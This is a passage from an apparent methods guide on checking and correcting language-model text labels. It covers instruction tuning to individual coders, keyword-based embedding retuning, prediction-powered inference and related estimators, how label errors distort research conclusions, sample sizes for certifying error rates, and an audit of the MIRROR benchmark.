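In *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later system, two trained coders separately labelled people's messages to AI companions, answering questions such as how intimate each message was. The software used some of each coder's labels to find GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes, turned these into general rules, and added the rules to the model's instructions. On messages the software had not used, average accuracy over four such questions rose from 58.5% to 71.5% for one coder and from 56.1% to 63.5% for the other. The coders had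 labelled between 124 and 330 messages for each question, far more than the examples available in the tweet experiment. The tasks and models also differed, so the number of labels may not be the only reason for the better result.

The improved instructions reflected one coder's judgements, which the other did not necessarily share. The two coders had agreed on only 35% of messages when judging intimacy. Instructions tuned to the first coder matched 75% of that coder's labels but 41% of the second's, and instructions tuned to the second matched 71% of the second's labels but 51% of the first's. The test had only 35 messages, but the gaps are large. A team that tunes instructions to one member's labels will apply that person's judgements to the whole collection, so it should settle such disagreements first.

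### Retuning the embeddings

Another option is to change the vectors so that texts the user considers similar end up close together. *KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) lets users do this by sorting keywords into groups. Someone studying risk factors for Covid-19 might put "nicotine", "smoking" and "smoker" in one group and "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy" in another. A third group holds words for subjects the user wants to exclude.

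The software retrieves the documents that contain these words, but some of them will be irrelevant. The keyword "baseball", for example, can bring up a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. The software therefore compares each document's vector with an average vector for each group, and keeps the document only if it is clearly closer to its own group than to any other. It then retrains the embedding model on the remaining documents, starting with the loss

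max(0, d_same − d_other + m)

where d_same is a document's distance from another in its group, d_other its distance from one in a different group, and m a safety margin. Suppose an article on smoking is 0.9 away from another article on smoking and 0.8 away from one on cancer. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and training moves the vectors to reduce it. A second step pulls each group towards its centre.

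Eight people took an average of 3.35 minutes to define two topics with KeySI, which uses keywords. They took 7.30 minutes with an older method, in which they dragged individual documents together on a map, and two ran out of time at ten minutes. All eight preferred keywords overall, but five found the document method better for understanding the topics. The document tool had no search function, so a version with search might have narrowed the gap.

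In separate tests on five pairs of topics, retuning separated the chosen topics much more clearly, raising the average silhouette from between 0.05 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.97. These scores cover only the two topics in each pair, so they do not measure whether other topics became more mixed. Zhu and colleagues do not establish whether the new vectors improve clustering or classification, so KeySI's accuracy cannot be compared with that of the other methods.

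Keywords work best for topics with their own vocabulary. They would be of little use for the TikTok comments, because people express hostility towards immigrants and criticism of immigration policy in many of the same words. Labelled examples or written rules can be used to distinguish the two. KeySI is more useful early on, when a user has a rough idea of the topics but has not yet labelled anything.

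## Using a checked sample to correct the totals

Kim and colleagues' propagated labels were often wrong for single features, but they may still have shown roughly how common each fault was. A company that forwards each complaint to the team responsible needs every label to be right, but if it only wants to know what share of its complaints are about price, wrongly included and wrongly excluded messages can cancel out. They seldom cancel exactly, but a person can estimate the difference by checking a random sample and subtract it from the total.

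Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Count an item as 1 if it belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected share is then

machine's average over all items + average of (human − machine) in the sample

Suppose a machine puts 30% of 100,000 messages under "price". A person labels 500 random messages without seeing the machine's labels, which turn out to include 40 false positives (−1 each) and 15 false negatives (+1 each). The average difference between the human and machine labels is (15 − 40)/500, or −5 points, so the corrected share is 25%. The 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of 3.8 points, and it would take about 870 of them to reach 2.9.

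The correction fixes the total but leaves almost all of the wrong labels in place. An error rate of 55 in 500 implies about 11,000 wrong labels in the whole collection, and the reviewer has found only 55 of them.

### Why a poor model saves little work

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Its 95% margin is

1.96 √(V(human − machine)/n + V(machine)/N)

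where V is the variance, n the number of checked items and N the number of items with only a machine label. With N near 100,000, the second term hardly matters. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of the differences is the machine's error rate minus the square of its average error, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show. Here that is 0.11 − 0.05², or 0.1075. The human labels themselves have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

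The machine's labels therefore make the estimate more precise only if their error rate is below roughly 19% for a group that makes up a quarter of the collection, or about 2% for a group that makes up 2% of it. For the smaller group, using a model that is 97% accurate would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the model.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the machine's labels a weight, λ:

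human average in the sample + λ (machine's average over all items − machine's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives essentially the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model is biased. With the best weight and a very large collection, the number of human labels needed is 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the machine, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. This saves 81% of the labels at a correlation of 0.9 but only 25% at 0.5.

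An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, uses the machine's sensitivity (the share of true members it finds) and specificity (the share of non-members it leaves out):

(machine's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 110/125 and specificity is 335/375, so this also gives 25%. The next table compares the margins for this machine and for a less accurate one that makes 75 false positives and 50 false negatives in the same 500 messages.

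| Method | Margin, 11% errors | Margin, 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Plain correction | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6 points | 9.3 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the plain correction always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. With the best weight, the poorer machine becomes useful again, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 14%.

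The project also has to estimate the best weight, which is hard with few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intervals promised in *PPI++*, which always improve on human labels alone, are guaranteed only for large samples. With few labels, the weighted method does better only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. A small pilot can show whether the model is worth using, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating a sample size from pilot results.

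### Small groups need their own samples

The size of the collection hardly affects the margin, so 500 checks are about as informative for ten million messages as for 100,000. For the same reason, a small part of the collection needs nearly as many checks as the whole to reach the same margin. If one region sends 2% of the messages, a random sample of 500 contains about ten from that region, and the estimated share of price complaints there has a margin of more than 25 points. To estimate the share in every region to within five points, a project with the 11% error rate needs about 165 checks per region, or 1,650 for ten regions.

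Applying a correction measured in one group to another can make a comparison between them less accurate. Suppose 20% of messages are about price both in a company's app and in its phone transcripts. In the app, the machine finds all of these but wrongly adds 10% of the other messages, so it labels 28% as about price. On the phone, where people hint at prices without naming them, it misses 40% of the messages about price and labels only 12%. The machine is 92% accurate in both groups, but its totals show a 16-point difference that doesn't exist. If the project corrects both totals with the app's sensitivity and specificity, the app's share becomes 20% and the phone's becomes 2%, so the false difference grows to 18 points.

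Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Language models graded answers to test questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Using shared error rates for the two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, although this takes some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

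### How label errors change research conclusions

Researchers often use labels to test whether two things are related, such as a politician's party and the topics of their bills. If labeling errors depend on party, they can create a false relationship or hide a real one. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. Adding more machine labels makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

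Their remedy, *design-based supervised learning*, gives every document a corrected label:

prediction + (human label − prediction) / π, if a person checked the document

prediction, if nobody did

Here π is the probability that the document is chosen for checking, which the researcher sets. In the price example, π is 500/100,000, or 1/200. Taking the machine's label as the prediction, each false positive in the sample gets the value 1 − 200 = −199 and each false negative gets 200. These values make no sense for a single message, but the sum over all messages is 30,000 − 40 × 200 + 15 × 200 = 25,000, the same total as before. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the two methods as closely related. Because this method gives every document a value, researchers can put the values straight into a regression.

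Egami and colleagues get their predictions from a classifier trained to predict the expert's label from the machine's label and other information. They rotate which parts of the sample it trains on, so that no document's expert label influences the prediction for that document.

They then estimated category sizes in 17 collections, most with about 500 texts, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels. The table shows three of the collections. Typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

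| Collection | Accuracy of machine labels | 95% intervals containing the truth, machine only | Typical error, machine only | Typical error, experts only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotions | 70% | 67% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The corrected intervals contained the true value about 94% to 96% of the time. For misinformation, the gain over using expert labels alone was equivalent to about a quarter of the expert labels, but for toxicity there was almost no gain. For emotions, the uncorrected labels gave the closest estimates on average because their errors largely cancelled out. A researcher could not have known this without expert labels, and the uncorrected intervals were still far too narrow.

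In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, tested 2,361 hypotheses on the models' labels, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some ideology and framing tasks. In one task, labels with an F1 of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

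A dishonest researcher could get a misleading result even more easily, by choosing among models and a few prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result this way for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

When they tested remedies, combining human and machine labels without a correction produced false effects in 30% to 38% of the cases where there was no effect, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Statistical corrections also greatly reduced false findings, and one reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the share of real effects missed was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrections than with the uncorrected mixtures. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because treating thousands of doubtful labels as facts makes it too easy to find effects.

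On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, which was better than any method that added machine labels. This seems to contradict the theory that a good correction never does worse than human labels alone. Mani and colleagues' result for small samples may explain some of the discrepancy, and many of the machine labels were probably too weakly correlated with the human ones to help. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should be wrong less often.

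Labelling errors are much less likely to account for a large difference between groups than a small one. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini classify 11,683 ideas from published papers and the ideas that nine language models proposed from the same background reading. It classified 12% of the human ideas as connecting separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Two of the researchers had checked its labels on 150 papers, with kappas above 0.8, but they had used the same papers to refine the categories. A check on published papers also doesn't establish how well GPT-5.4-mini classifies ideas written by models. Its error rates would have to differ greatly between the two groups to produce a gap of 35 points, so the models probably do propose this kind of idea more often, but the exact percentages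 are less certain.

### How many checks certify a collection

A random sample can also support a claim about label quality. If a reviewer checks 300 random items and finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, because a sample of 300 from a collection with 1% errors would contain no errors about 5% of the time. When a reviewer finds no errors in n random items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The table shows how many items a project needs to check to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given level.

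| Claim | If the sample has no errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The project has to choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before it starts. If it keeps checking until the figures look good, the 95% no longer applies.

A test that allows no errors can also reject good work. If only 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time, so the project will usually fail to show that the rate is below 1%. A larger sample with a few permitted errors gives the project a better chance.

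### The MIRROR audit

Wang (*MIRROR*, 2026) used such a sample to check a benchmark that tests whether language models know their own limits. Software scores the models' answers. Wang judged 420 items from six of the experiments with the automatic scores hidden, and Wang's judgments matched the scores on 89.8% of the items.

| Experiment | Items checked | Agreement | Highest rate of scoring errors still plausible |
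|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 86% | 9% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 6% |
| 4 | 25 | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 25 | 100% | 11% |
| 6b | 220 (all) | 84% | not applicable |
| 9 | 50 | 98% | 6% |

The last column is the 95% upper limit for what Wang calls genuine labelling errors, calculated from the counts. Wang found only one, in experiment 1, and reports a genuine error rate of 0.24%. But Wang stratified the sample by drawing a set number of items from each experiment, so neither 0.24% nor 89.8% describes the whole benchmark. More than half of the sampled items come from experiment 6b, which had the lowest agreement. If each experiment counted equally, agreement would be 94.7%. Estimating a figure for the whole benchmark would require weighting each experiment by its number of scored answers.

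Most of the disagreements, 40 in all, were parsing errors, in which the software misread a model's answer. These errors affected 35 of the 220 items in experiment 6b. Wang counts them separately, which helps find the cause, but a misread answer distorts a total as much as a mislabelled one.

Wang also had five people independently judge 600 items. All five agreed on 85.5% of them, and pairs of raters agreed on 90% to 96%. Some of the disagreement between Wang and the software may therefore be ordinary variation between human raters.

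### Why some human sampling has to continue

Disagreement among readers also limits how far a better model can replace people. Suppose readers split evenly over whether 10% of the messages are about price and agree on the rest. Even a model that estimated the split exactly for every message could not predict one reader's answers on that 10%. The differences between human and machine then have a variance of at least 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so 500 checks leave a margin of at least 1.4 points, which only more human judgements can reduce.

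Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They studied websites that rank language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The website decides which models to compare next, and another model predicts people's preferences. If people's preferences vary and the chance of asking about a particular pair of models falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed, where four times as many rounds halve the margin of error. Slower improvement is still possible. The limit doesn't apply if the predicting model gets every human answer right, because the human and machine terms in the correction then cancel out.

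A good model still reduces the sampling needed. In Sargent and colleagues' simulations, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

### What breaks the correction

The formulas assume that every item had a known chance of being checked. Suppose, as in the earlier example, software flags 2,000 of 10,000 messages, with 700 errors among the flagged messages and 300 among the rest. A reviewer checks one in four of the flagged messages and one in 20 of the others, and finds about 175 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. The raw error rate in this sample is 21%, twice the true rate. Multiplying the counts by 4 and 20 gives the correct total of 700 + 300 = 1,000 errors.

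If the reviewer checks only the flagged messages, weighting cannot correct for the confident errors, because they had no chance of being sampled. Egami and colleagues therefore require every document to have a nonzero probability of being sampled. For the same reason, a sample from January cannot reliably correct the labels for June, when customers may be complaining about something new.

If a team rewrites the model's instructions until they work well on the 500 checked messages, the model will make fewer errors on those messages than on the others, and a correction based on them will be too small. The team should measure the errors on messages it didn't use to improve the instructions.

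Anchoring does similar damage, and the results look more precise. Suppose the reviewer of the 500 price messages sees the machine's labels and notices only 20 of the 40 false positives and 8 of the 15 false negatives. The corrected share is then 27.6% with a margin of 2.1 points, a range that excludes the true 25%. A reviewer who approved every label would confirm the machine's 30% with almost no margin. An anchored reviewer can also approve bad labels. If the reviewer misses 40% of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%.

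Hiding the machine's label from reviewers prevents anchoring, but they can still make mistakes, and the correction treats their judgments as the truth. This matters most for rare groups. If 1% of messages report fraud and the reviewer wrongly marks 2% of the others as fraud, the corrected share will be about 3%, no matter how large the sample is.
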